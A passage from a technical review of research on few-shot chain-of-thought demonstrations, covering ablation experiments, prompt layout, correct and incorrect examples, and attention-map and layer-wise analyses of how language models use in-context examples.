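Cheng and colleagues present these results as further support for zero-shot prompting, and in practice they are. But the demonstrations did affect Qwen2.5-32B, which lost 75 points on the LSAT questions. Its few-shot score is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, which suggests that some outputs had no usable answer. Cheng and colleagues did see repetitive and illogical text, particularly from the smaller models. The demonstrations evidently disrupted the output, whether or not they also affected the reasoning.

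The evidence from GSM8K and MATH better supports the claim that the demonstrations are unnecessary than the claim that the model ignores them. The study also reports low attention to the demonstrations, but this is a different kind of evidence from accuracy.

### Why a harmless change says little

An ablation can show which part of a demonstration helps only if the intact demonstration helps. Otherwise the share of gain retained is not meaningful, as was the case for UL2. On MATH, the tuned Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.34 points lower with intact demonstrations than in the zero-shot baseline, so the formula divides by −0.34. The altered scores below are invented.

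| Score with damaged demonstrations | Change from intact | "Share of gain retained" |
|---|---|---|
| 81.0% | −0.3 points | 188% |
| 81.3% | none | 100% |
| 81.5% | +0.2 points | 41% |
| 82.0% | +0.7 points | −106% |

The supposed share falls as the score improves, and score differences well within the noise change it by hundreds of percentage points. The same formula would work for the base model, whose gain is 5.22 points. If fully masked solutions lowered its score to 71.0%, they would retain 8% of the gain, and at 75.5% they would retain 94%. Either result would be evidence about whether the content mattered.

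The noise test therefore can't distinguish between the accounts of what demonstrations do, because they all predict the flat scores that Cheng and colleagues found. If demonstrations teach a method, a model that can already use the method does just as well when they are unreadable. If they elicit an ability, the instruction to reason step by step can do that instead. If they set the format, the instruction to use a box also does that.

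The test does show that the models are robust to noisy examples. Several thousand words of scrambled reasoning mostly did not disrupt the models' answers or lead them to write scrambled reasoning of their own. To learn which part of a demonstration matters, one would have to run the same noise test on a model that gains from intact demonstrations under corrected scoring.

### Which models still gain

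Cheng and colleagues found such models when they repeated the comparison on smaller and older ones.

| Model | Parameters | Effect of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | Large gain |
| Qwen-7B | 7 billion | Large gain |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | Large gain |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | None, best without them |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | None, best without them |

Model size alone does not explain why demonstrations help some models and not others. Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without demonstrations, while Qwen-7B, an earlier model from the same company with more than four times as many parameters, did better with them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models were trained on so much worked reasoning that they no longer need examples.

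Their general conclusion is that demonstrations do not improve the reasoning of strong models, but this is true by definition because they call a model strong if its zero-shot chain-of-thought accuracy exceeds its few-shot accuracy. Oddly, this definition also makes the base version of Qwen2.5-72B weak on GSM8K, despite its 90% score, while Llama 3.2 3B counts as strong. Their empirical finding is that most of the recent instruction-tuned models they tested scored higher with zero-shot prompts than with few-shot ones.

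This finding fits the results from 2022. The models of that time resembled today's weak ones, and demonstrations raised text-davinci-002's score eight points above what it achieved with "Let's think step by step". Because demonstrations helped these models, selection methods such as choosing complex solutions could raise accuracy further. Comparisons of PaLM with Flan-PaLM, its further-trained version, had already shown that training can remove the need for relevant rationales.

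*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports the same kind of difference in a more recent pair of models. The base version of Gemma 2 9B scored 50% on GSM8K without demonstrations and 76% with three. The instruction-tuned version scored 86.5%, so the demonstrations closed about 70% of the gap. Even with demonstrations, the base model did not write in numbered steps, so the gain did not depend on that layout, though clearer final answers could account for some of it.

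The same doubt applies to the weak models in the study by Cheng and colleagues, who argue that any gain remaining after corrected scoring must come from better reasoning. But the corrected rule favours prompts that show a boxed answer, and weak models may not box their answers without an example. Scoring with a judge that also accepts unboxed answers would show how much of the gain comes from better reasoning.

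### Replications and exceptions

Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-SEM*, used such a judge alongside a rule for extracting numbers when they tested 14 recent models on GSM8K and on rewritten versions of its problems. The main experiments had no demonstrations. Additional experiments with eight demonstrations showed consistent trends in how much accuracy falls on the rewritten problems, but these trends don't show whether demonstrations help on the originals. No published study appears to have repeated the noise test on models from 2026.

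Large gains still occur in some settings. *LogicDiff* (2026) tested a diffusion language model, which starts with a fully masked answer and fills in the tokens over many steps instead of writing from left to right. The model scored 22.0% on GSM8K without demonstrations and 70.0% with eight. The runs with demonstrations also allowed 512 tokens of output instead of 256, so the longer limit may explain part of the gain.

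The study's method, which guides the filling-in process, raised the zero-shot score to 60.7% within the shorter limit. That increase was 81% of the apparent gain from demonstrations. The model must already have been able to solve most of these problems, which suggests that demonstrations mainly helped it use that ability. The method added nothing when the prompt included eight demonstrations.

A limit on output length may also explain why the choice of demonstrations affected how well a Qwen2.5 model did in another study. In *GRAD*, Gabouj, Charaf and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write short demonstrations tailored to each question. Qwen2.5-14B consistently did better with these than with solved examples retrieved from a database. But Gabouj and colleagues cut off every answer at 256 tokens, whereas Cheng and colleagues allowed 4,096. Under a tight limit, a concise example can help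 a capable model just by getting it to finish before the cutoff.

Demonstrations can also help strong models greatly when the task is unfamiliar. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models had to predict which word lay two steps to the right in a graph, without writing out any reasoning. GPT-6.1-Terra, a recent OpenAI model, scored above 80% with 32 demonstrations, and strong models in general gained substantially. School arithmetic offers much less room for such gains because the models already know it. On harder mathematics, demonstrations can even lower accuracy, as *From Harm to Help* (2025) found for reasoning models on a competition exam.

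### The same examples inline and as chat turns

The effect of demonstrations also depends on where they go in the prompt. Instruction-tuned models learn from conversations in which special markers separate the user's messages from the model's replies. An experimenter can write demonstrations *inline*, in the user's message just before the test question, or as earlier *chat turns*, with each question as a user message and each answer as a reply that the model seems to have given.

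*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) compared these layouts on ARC-Easy, a set of 2,365 multiple-choice science questions. Both layouts used the same two solved examples and four wordings of the instruction. The table gives the average accuracy over the four wordings.

| Accuracy (%) | No examples | Two inline | Two as chat turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88 | 67 | 89 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63 | 33 | 73 |
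| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68 | 54 | 73 |
| Falcon3-3B | 86 | 88 | 88 |

Two inline examples lowered the scores of three of the four models by 15 to 30 points and slightly raised the score of the fourth, Falcon3-3B. The same examples as chat turns improved all four models' scores, though Falcon3-3B again gained only slightly and Llama 3.2 3B gained only about one point. The wording of the instruction also affected scores. With one wording, Llama 3.2 3B scored 37% with inline examples and 90% with the same examples as chat turns.

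The experiment did not involve chain-of-thought. The examples contained only questions and answer letters, and Li and Ni took the most probable letter as the model's answer, so the model could not reason in writing. The size of the effect may be quite different on GSM8K. However, because Li and Ni scored a fixed set of letters, the inline losses can't come from a program that failed to find the answer in a long output.

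If layout has a similar effect on worked solutions, a comparison between few-shot and zero-shot prompting measures the effect of layout as well as the model's ability. Llama 3.2 3B, which did best without demonstrations in the study by Cheng and colleagues, is also the model that lost accuracy on ARC-Easy when demonstrations were inline but not when they were chat turns. CommonsenseQA and the LSAT would also be good tests of layout for the Qwen2.5 models, whose scores collapsed on both even though they could answer most of the questions zero-shot.

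## Evidence that models use the content of examples

Changing only the content of demonstrations can shift accuracy by tens of percentage points on tasks outside mathematics, and for some models in mathematics too. On GSM8K, such changes often make little difference to strong models, and some researchers conclude that these models ignore demonstrations.

Much of that movement is downward, so it helps to separate three properties of a demonstration. A demonstration is *correct* if it answers its own question correctly. Its content is *used* if different content would have changed the model's output. It is *useful* if it raises accuracy on the problems the model has to solve. None of these guarantees the others, and a model can do worse because it used a correct demonstration.

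### Correct demonstrations that lower accuracy

In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) made demonstrations that are correct but harmful. A *task-preserving change* replaces an input *x* with a new input *x′* and pairs it with *g(x′)*, where *g* gives the right answer for every input. For example, changing "can" to "can't" in the positive sentence "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" makes it negative, so the label changes too. Other changes only add irrelevant details and leave the answer the same.

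They define the utility of a demonstration by removing it from the prompt:

**utility = error rate without the demonstration − error rate with it**

If a model gets 5% of test items wrong without a demonstration and 8% wrong with it, the demonstration's utility is −3 points. Unlike its correctness, a demonstration's utility also depends on the rest of the prompt and on the test items. The experiments changed many demonstrations at once, so they measure the effect of whole sets of them.

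In the first task, the models labeled film-review sentences from SST-2 after seeing 32 demonstrations. They could answer only with one of the two labels, so answer extraction cannot explain any difference. As a control, the team replaced the demonstration sentences with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east."

| Accuracy (%) | No demonstrations | Intact | Half changed | All changed | All neutral facts |
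|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

With every demonstration changed, Llama 3.1 8B scored 32 points lower than with no demonstrations. The neutral facts lowered its score by only about three points, although neither "positive" nor "negative" is a correct answer for a sentence about the sun. For this model, correct demonstrations lowered the score far more than demonstrations with no correct answer.

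The changed sentences probably do harm because they still look so much like ordinary ones. A sentence that contains "wonderful" but is labeled "negative" looks as if its label has been flipped to a model that relies on individual words. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the model treats the reversal as part of the task and applies it to ordinary sentences. In line with this, changed sentences that looked less like the originals did less harm when they made up a small share of the prompt.

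### The same demonstrations on different test sentences

The scores of the largest recent models barely changed, but this may not mean that they ignore the demonstrations. They already label these sentences almost perfectly, and the zero-shot scores suggest that the test set has only about 110 sentences. A second test used the same prompts on test sentences altered in the same kind of way, which left the larger models' scores more room to change.

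| Accuracy (%) | Test sentences | No demonstrations | Intact | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | ordinary | 98.2 | 98.9 | 66.0 |
| | changed | 93.6 | 62.6 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ordinary | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| | changed | 79.1 | 37.3 | 99.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | ordinary | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| | changed | 89.1 | 80.2 | 99.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | ordinary | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
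| | changed | 97.3 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

Qwen2.5-32B scored perfectly on ordinary sentences, which made its demonstrations seem to have no effect. On the changed sentences, the intact demonstrations lowered its accuracy by 42 points and the changed ones raised it by 20. Both sets are correct and have the same format, so the model must have been using their content.

Of the 15 models, 11 did better on the changed sentences with changed demonstrations than with intact ones. The two smallest recent models did worse. Qwen3.5-2B, for example, fell from 39.2% to 15.8%, so matching the demonstrations to the test does not always help. Gemma 4 31B scored the same with both sets, and the results cannot show whether it ignored the difference or handled both kinds of sentence too well for it to matter.

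### Distractions in logic and word problems

ProverQA is a set of logic puzzles in which the model reads some facts and decides whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. Qiu and colleagues added distracting facts to the demonstrations, such as Bob being a famous musician in a puzzle about Alice, and shuffled the order of the facts. They kept each demonstration's question, reasoning and answer the same. The table gives results on the hardest puzzles with eight demonstrations.

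| Accuracy (%) | No demonstrations | Intact | All changed | Share of gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0 | 57.8 | 51.9 | −23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.3 | 75.0 | 69.7 | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.5 | 74.5 | 67.6 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.3 | 75.2 | 71.5 | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 | 90% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 84.6 | no gain |

Demonstrations raised Qwen2.5-72B's score by 16 points on these puzzles, but gave it no gain on GSM8K once the scoring was corrected. Some of the 16-point gain may come from format, because the prompt asks for a structured output with separate fields for reasoning and answer. The loss from altering the demonstrations is harder to attribute to format, because the altered versions use exactly the same output format. Altering them made almost no difference on the easiest puzzles.

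For mathematics, the team added irrelevant numbers to word problems from the PROBLEMATHIC benchmark. For instance, a problem about adding 7 marbles to 4 also gives their weight in kilograms. The solutions ignore the extra numbers. With 16 such demonstrations, Llama 2 7B's score on the complex problems fell from 50.5% to 28.2%. The 13B and 70B versions' scores did not fall on those problems, though the 70B version lost about six points on the simple ones.

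The smallest model lost almost half of its accuracy with these demonstrations, even though each one shows how to solve a problem without being distracted. However, the mathematics results cover only the Llama 2 family from 2023 and include no scores without demonstrations. They show that content can matter in word problems, but they provide little evidence about current models.

### Solutions to similar problems

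According to *From Harm to Help*, DeepSeek cautioned that few-shot chain-of-thought prompts may lower its reasoning models' performance and chose to evaluate them without demonstrations. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models also recommends avoiding chain-of-thought prompts, though the term can also mean an instruction to think step by step without examples.

Such losses may occur because the usual demonstrations date from a time of weaker models and contain short solutions that may hold a reasoning model back. *From Harm to Help* tested this with long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. For each test question, a search program found the most similar solved problems in a collection of about 114,000. The paper tested three Qwen3 models and two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

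Better demonstrations lowered accuracy on both benchmarks. On AIME 2025, a 30-problem American competition exam, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, one demonstration lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points, and three lowered it by 4 to 8. The two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions also lost accuracy, so an unfamiliar style does not fully explain the losses.

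The paper attributes much of the loss to copying. In its main example, the demonstration problem is to form two four-digit numbers that are as close together as possible from the digits 1 to 8, and the solution splits the digits into two groups that each sum to about 18. The test problem asks how many eight-digit numbers using each of those digits once are divisible by 22. The model copied the idea of two groups, and its solution stated that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each sum to 18.

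The conclusion is true, although the paper presents this step as a mistake. A number is divisible by 11 only if those two sums differ by a multiple of 11. The digits sum to 36, so the difference must be even, which leaves only 0 and 22. A difference of 22 would require sums of 29 and 7, but four different digits from this set sum to at least 10. Both sums are therefore 18. The model seems to have copied a step that happened to be right, without justifying it.

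Another example shows how a rule from a demonstration can make a solution wrong. Eight people choose seats in a row of 16 chairs so that nobody sits next to two others, meaning no three consecutive chairs are occupied. The demonstration's problem rules out adjacent pairs, and the model applied that stricter rule, which allows only nine of the 2,907 valid choices.

These are selected cases, and the paper gives no count of how often copying caused a wrong answer. But they show that the models sometimes reuse particular steps from the demonstrations.

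### Extracting the method first

The proposed remedy, Insight-to-Solve, withholds the demonstration's solution during the final attempt. The model first compares the demonstration's question with the new one, then lists techniques from the solution that might carry over, and finally solves the new problem using that list. An extended version also lets the model check and revise its work.

The table compares the method with majority voting, in which the model solves the problem several times without demonstrations and gives its most common answer. Voting with three answers takes about as many passes over the question as the basic method, and voting with 32 takes about as many as the extended method.

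| AIME 2025 (%) | One attempt, no demonstrations | Basic method | Three votes | Extended method | 32 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 41.3 | 39.3 | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0 | 48.0 | 46.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0 | 54.0 | 51.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 |

Every model did better with the method than with no demonstrations, so the method more than recovers the loss from demonstrations. It is less clear that the demonstrations themselves were useful, because the basic method beat three votes by less than one problem out of 30, and 32 votes beat the extended method for all three models. Much of the gain may come from giving the model several passes at the problem. Running the same procedure with an unrelated demonstration would show how much the extracted techniques contribute.

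### Whether any added text would do the same

The DeepSeek-R1 solutions used for AIME average about 6,100 tokens, and the longest has nearly 14,000. Perhaps any text of that length would have lowered the scores. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before each of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 73.8% to 64.0%, and its reasoning shrank from about 24,200 tokens to 11,900. Qwen3.5-27B fell from 74.5% to 67.8%, while Gemini 3 Flash Preview lost only 2.5 points.

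The plays did not appear to confuse the models, which mentioned them briefly, if at all, before working on the problem. The models mostly cut back on checking. In an analysis of Qwen3-32B on easier problems, the reasoning was 12% shorter than usual up to the first candidate answer and 36% shorter after it.

Shorter reasoning does not always lower accuracy. The largest reduction in reasoning length was 74%, for Gemini 3 Flash Preview on GPQA Diamond, and its accuracy fell by less than a point. In that condition, the question followed an unrelated one in the same chat, much like a single demonstration in chat form. The same setup lowered accuracy on the olympiad problems by 0.3 to 7.5 points, depending on the model. The upper end of that range overlaps with the losses that *From Harm to Help* reports from one demonstration.

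Replacing Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas and their proofs hardly changed the results. Accuracy went from 64.0% to 63.5% for gpt-oss-120b and from 67.8% to 68.0% for Qwen3.5-27B. But Rodionov and colleagues did not choose the lemmas to resemble the test problems, so a solution that misleadingly looks relevant could still do more harm than Shakespeare.

Added length cannot explain the sentiment results, because the intact and changed sentences differ by only a few words and the model answers without writing any reasoning. Length is still a plausible explanation for the losses on AIME, because no condition used unrelated text of the same length. Testing it would require putting different kinds of text, all equally long, before the same problems.

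| Text before the problem | If only length matters | If similar content also misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Solution to a similar problem | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls most |
| Solution to an unrelated problem | Same fall | Smaller fall |
| Similar solution with its words shuffled | Same fall | Smaller fall |
| Text on another subject | Same fall | Smaller fall |

Both effects could be present. Every text would then lower accuracy, but the similar solution would lower it more. Recording the length of the reasoning and the number of copied steps would help separate the two effects.

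In *From Harm to Help*, removing a demonstration after the model had reasoned with it, but before the final answer, recovered part of the loss. This does not settle whether models use the content of examples, because Rodionov and colleagues saw something similar with text that had nothing to copy. They took reasoning that Gemma 4 31B had written after the Shakespeare passage and told the model to check everything again. It reached 71.8% with the passage removed and 68.3% with it kept.

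### Wrong solutions that help and wrong solutions that harm

Incorrect content can raise accuracy if the prompt presents it as a mistake. *No Need for Explanations* compared ordinary chain-of-thought demonstrations with ones that also include a wrong solution to the same question, labelled as incorrect and placed before the right one. Across seven models and four mathematics datasets, adding the wrong solutions raised accuracy by 1.6 points on average.

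That average covers large differences between models.

| GSM8K accuracy (%) | Right solutions only | Wrong and right solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Command R+ Refresh | 75.6 | 86.3 |
| Command R+ | 69.7 | 79.9 |
| Titan Text G1 Express | 29.7 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 91.8 | 93.3 |
| Command R Refresh | 78.9 | 79.2 |
| WizardLM | 91.3 | 91.5 |
| Command R | 63.1 | 60.5 |

Extra length does not explain the gains. The researchers tested 14 correct demonstrations in place of the usual eight, which made the prompt about as long as the one with wrong solutions. Averaged over the models, including wrong solutions still gave better results at solving and editing on every dataset. With Command R+, adding a wrong solution to each question also worked better than adding a second correct one in almost every comparison. The model must therefore have gained something from the mistakes, or from the contrast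 between the correct and wrong solutions, that more correct examples did not provide.

Adding an explanation of each mistake to the demonstrations removed much of the benefit, lowering accuracy on new problems by 1.9 points compared with showing the two solutions alone. In a related task, models wrote comments on new wrong answers. These comments shared more phrases with the explanations when the prompt included them than when it didn't. The researchers suggest that the models copied the style of the explanations too closely.

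A wrong solution does much more harm when it is an attempt at the same problem the model has to solve. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two failed draft solutions and told them to check each draft before writing their own. These drafts test whether a model can read faulty reasoning without being misled by it, though they are not demonstrations. The team used the harder problems in each benchmark, those for which strong open models had produced both right and wrong solutions.

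| Accuracy (%) | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2025 | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5, AIME 2025 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, AIME 2025 | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |

The AIME figures come from only 13 problems, each attempted 16 times, so the small losses of the two proprietary models could easily be due to chance. The open models also had large losses on several other benchmarks. Correct drafts lengthen the prompt too, but they generally raised accuracy, so length alone does not explain the harm.

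The wrong drafts also shaped the form of new answers. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues represented each attempt as a tree and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Models' answers were closer to a wrong draft when they had seen it than when they had seen no draft.

Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not prevent this, and it did not always help when a model worked this out itself. On a set of problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, GPT-OSS-20B solved 58.6% without a draft, but 33.9% in the runs where it had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. The two figures cover different mixes of problems, because some drafts are easier to reject than others. Some models from Nvidia's Nemotron family, by contrast, recovered or did better than without a draft once they had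 spotted the error.

### Rules that only the examples contain

The nine datasets in *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) use rules that a model can learn only from the examples, unlike school mathematics problems. Some tasks involve transforming a grid or a list of numbers, and others involve translating into an artificial language. In an invented example, the prompt might show that 3, 5, 8 becomes 8, 5, 3 and ask what happens to 2, 9, 4. A model that copied only the format would answer with three numbers, but it would need the example's content to learn that it should reverse their order.

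The 16 models answered about 30% of the questions correctly when they gave the answer directly. When they reasoned in writing first, accuracy was 5.1 points lower. Both conditions used the same examples, which contained only inputs and outputs. The comparison therefore measures the effect of written reasoning in the model's output and doesn't directly test rationales in demonstrations.

Many of the models' correct answers came from examples whose rule they could not state. On MiniSCAN, which uses made-up words, models that reasoned in writing answered 16.7% of the questions correctly. In separate tests, they could both state the rule and apply it when it was given to them on only 5.3% of the questions.

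Writing out reasoning also puts distance between the examples and the answer. To measure this effect, Zheng and colleagues had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down to one before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the recitation grew longer. On two of the datasets, however, reciting irrelevant text did less harm than reasoning, so distance cannot be the only problem. The models often wrote down a wrong rule and then answered with that rule in their context.

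Reasoning models had the same difficulty. On three of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8% accuracy, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model that answered directly, averaged 28.4%. The reasoning models as a group wrote about 40 times as many tokens as the models that answered directly. Moving the written reasoning to the start of the prompt, so that the examples again came right before the question, raised accuracy substantially, but it stayed below the accuracy of answering directly.

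## Attention maps, internal measurements and Bayesian explanations

Accuracy experiments change the prompt and record the output. Other researchers have examined the models' internals to see what the demonstrations contribute to the computation, most often using maps of attention weights.

A language model updates its representation of each token by mixing in information from earlier tokens. Attention weights are the proportions of that mix, so the weights from any one token sum to 1. Each layer has several *heads*, each with its own set of weights.

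### What three studies read from the maps

Cheng and colleagues plotted the attention weights of Qwen2.5-7B on few-shot prompts. Their main figure shows one head in the last layer for one randomly chosen GSM8K problem, and an appendix shows averages over the heads in each layer for both GSM8K and MATH. The tokens in the model's solution attended little to the demonstrations and much more to the test question and its instruction. A demonstration written by DeepSeek-R1 received slightly more weight than traditional ones, but accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model largely ignores demonstrations.

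The colours in these maps do not represent the weights directly. To make small values visible, the team took logarithms and rescaled them, approximately as follows:

**plotted value = 1 + ln(weight) / 15**

| Actual weight | Plotted value |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.69 |
| 0.001 | 0.54 |
| 0.0001 | 0.39 |
| 0.00001 | 0.23 |

Each colour also represents a single token, so a mostly blue region doesn't show how much weight the demonstrations received in total. If 1,200 demonstration tokens each received a weight of 0.0003, each would appear at 0.46, below the middle of the scale, but together they would receive 36% of the attention.

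Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, compared attention maps from a prompt with ordinary demonstrations and one with Greek letters in place of the numbers. For each prompt token, they took the largest attention weight it received from the test question or the model's solution, and averaged this over the test questions. In PaLM 62B the two maps were nearly identical, and accuracy on GSM8K hardly changed either. They infer that the model probably works the same way with both prompts.

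However, prompts with similar maps can produce quite different results. The maps were also nearly identical on a task about dates, where placeholders lowered accuracy from about 45% to 37%. On a sorting task with equally similar maps, the model often got different problems right with the two prompts. Cohen's kappa was only 0.23, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

In the same study, PaLM gave roughly equal attention to the equations in the GSM8K demonstrations and to the surrounding words, but removing the words reduced accuracy more. Removing the equations lowered accuracy from 27.4% to 21.5%, leaving 66% of the gain over answer-only prompting. Removing the words instead lowered it to 10.0%, eliminating the gain.

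Qiu and colleagues mapped how two models divided attention among 32 film-review demonstrations. The first four were ordinary sentences, and the other 28 were the correctly labelled but altered sentences that had lowered accuracy in their main experiment. Both models gave most weight to the demonstrations nearest the test sentence, but the larger model gave more weight than the smaller one to the four ordinary sentences at the start. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why larger models cope better with altered demonstrations.

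If the attention weight on demonstrations near the test sentence reflected their influence, altering those demonstrations should reduce accuracy the most. The table shows accuracy with 28 of the 32 demonstrations altered.

| Accuracy (%) | Altered ones first | Altered ones last | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 70.1 | 58.1 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.2 | 92.8 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.6 | 98.9 | 93.1 |

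Only Llama 2 7B fits that expectation. The other two models did best when the altered demonstrations came last.

### Why a low weight can hide a large influence

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh call it an open question whether attention weights explain a model's output, and cite papers on both sides, including *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) and a reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019). They say there is some evidence that attention can serve as an explanation, and they use attention weights only to support their accuracy results. Qiu and colleagues also define a demonstration's influence separately from its attention score.

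A low attention weight does not necessarily mean that a token has little effect, mainly because the effect also depends on the vector of information that the weight multiplies. A small weight on a large vector can contribute more than a large weight on a small one. In PaLM's higher layers, much of the attention went to the start-of-sequence marker, which has no content of its own.

Information from the demonstrations can also reach the solution indirectly, through the test question. It can pass to the question's tokens in an early layer and from them to the solution's tokens in a later one. Attention from the solution would then be high on the question and low on the demonstrations, as in the maps of Qwen2.5-7B, even if the solution depended on both.

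In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) found such a relay in a simpler setting. They gave LLaMA models strings of random tokens in which only two neighbouring tokens stayed the same from one string to the next. After several repetitions, the probability of the repeated tokens rose from almost 0 to about 0.4. When they blocked each token in LLaMA-65B from attending to the one before it, the effect shrank by a factor of ten. Copying therefore depended on a chain of links between neighbouring tokens, and an attention map of the final step alone would miss most of that chain.

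Attention maps from the LSAT questions would be a useful control for Qwen2.5-7B, because demonstrations sharply lowered its accuracy there. If the demonstrations received equally little weight on those questions, low weight could not mean that they have no effect on the model's answers. A causal test on GSM8K could block attention from the solution to the demonstrations while still letting the test question attend to them. Any change in the answers would then come from removing the solution's direct attention to the demonstrations.

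### How demonstrations change the probability of a rationale

Yan and colleagues also measured the probability that LLaMA would produce the correct solution to a GSM8K problem. Each demonstration had a question, the sentence "Let's think step by step", and a worked solution. The probability rose as they added demonstrations, even when they replaced the questions with random tokens. But the probability of the solution's first token fell significantly without the questions.

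A likely reason is that a solution often opens with a name or object from its question, as in "Janet sells". When random tokens replace the questions, the demonstrations no longer show that connection. After the opening, the earlier words of the solution help to predict the rest.

This supports the view that demonstrations make a certain kind of text more likely, whether or not the prompt shows which problem each solution answers. But it is weak evidence about correctness. If the score averages over tokens, as the paper's other measures do, a common word such as "so" counts as much as the number that decides the answer, and the average could rise substantially without the model solving more problems.

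The template had a clearer effect. Demonstrations made LLaMA more likely to write "Let's think step by step", but almost all of that increase vanished when the team also replaced the line break before the sentence with random tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, LLaMA-65B became less likely to answer with one of the letters A to D when the team replaced the option letters and the word "Answer:" with equivalents, but not when it hid the questions and the text of the options.

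Repetition also changed which letter the model chose. The team rearranged the options so that D was the correct answer in all five demonstrations. Compared with balanced demonstrations, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 77.2% on test questions whose answer was D and fell from 64.4% to 58.1% on the others. Every demonstration was still correct, so this loss came from the repeated answer letter.

### Following wrong labels through the layers

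*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) traced the effect of false demonstrations through the layers of 11 models, using 14 classification datasets and up to 40 demonstrations. The false demonstrations gave every example of a given class the same wrong label, so the errors followed a rule.

A model normally turns its final internal state into a prediction. The team applied the same conversion to the state *h* after each earlier layer *ℓ*, a method called the *logit lens*:

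**scores after layer ℓ = W × LayerNorm(h)**

*W* is the model's own output matrix, and LayerNorm is its usual rescaling step. The method needs no further training and gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer.

In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, accuracy with correct and false demonstrations was similar up to about layer 13, then diverged on all but two of the datasets. With false demonstrations, stopping after layer 16 improved accuracy on all but one dataset compared with running the whole model. Predictions from the earlier layers still tended towards the right answer despite the false labels.

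The team then removed parts of the later layers. The figures below are averages over the datasets, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

| Accuracy (%) | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, whole model | 42.0 | 37.4 | 45.2 |
| False labels, late layers removed | 44.6 | 47.7 | 46.1 |
| False labels, only late attention heads removed | 46.1 | 47.6 | 44.4 |
| Correct labels, whole model | 54.2 | 65.5 | 61.7 |
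| Correct labels, late layers removed | 53.7 | 64.0 | 62.2 |

For GPT-J, removing the late attention heads recovered about ten points, as much as removing the late layers. The effect was smaller in GPT2-XL and absent or negligible in GPT-NeoX, so the size of GPT-J's gain is not typical. Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern as GPT-J, and its predictions after layer 19 outperformed its final predictions on all 14 datasets.

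Halawi and colleagues next looked for the attention heads responsible. They used a toy task of sorting words into plants, sports and animals, and ranked each head by how much more attention it gave to the labels of same-class examples than to other labels. If "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" are all labeled "sport", a high-ranking head attends to those labels when the test word is "beet". The five top-ranked heads in GPT-J also raised the score of the false label well above that of the true one.

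Switching off these five heads, about 1% of the total, closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and false demonstrations. It reduced accuracy only slightly after correct demonstrations. Switching off five random heads had little effect. The team chose the heads using only the toy task, so the heads' role carried over to real datasets.

This is stronger evidence than an attention map because it changes the computation and measures the result. It also shows why averages over heads can mislead, because a few heads can have a large effect while most of the layer does something else. The remaining 61% of the gap may come from other components, or partly from damage done by setting a head's output to zero.

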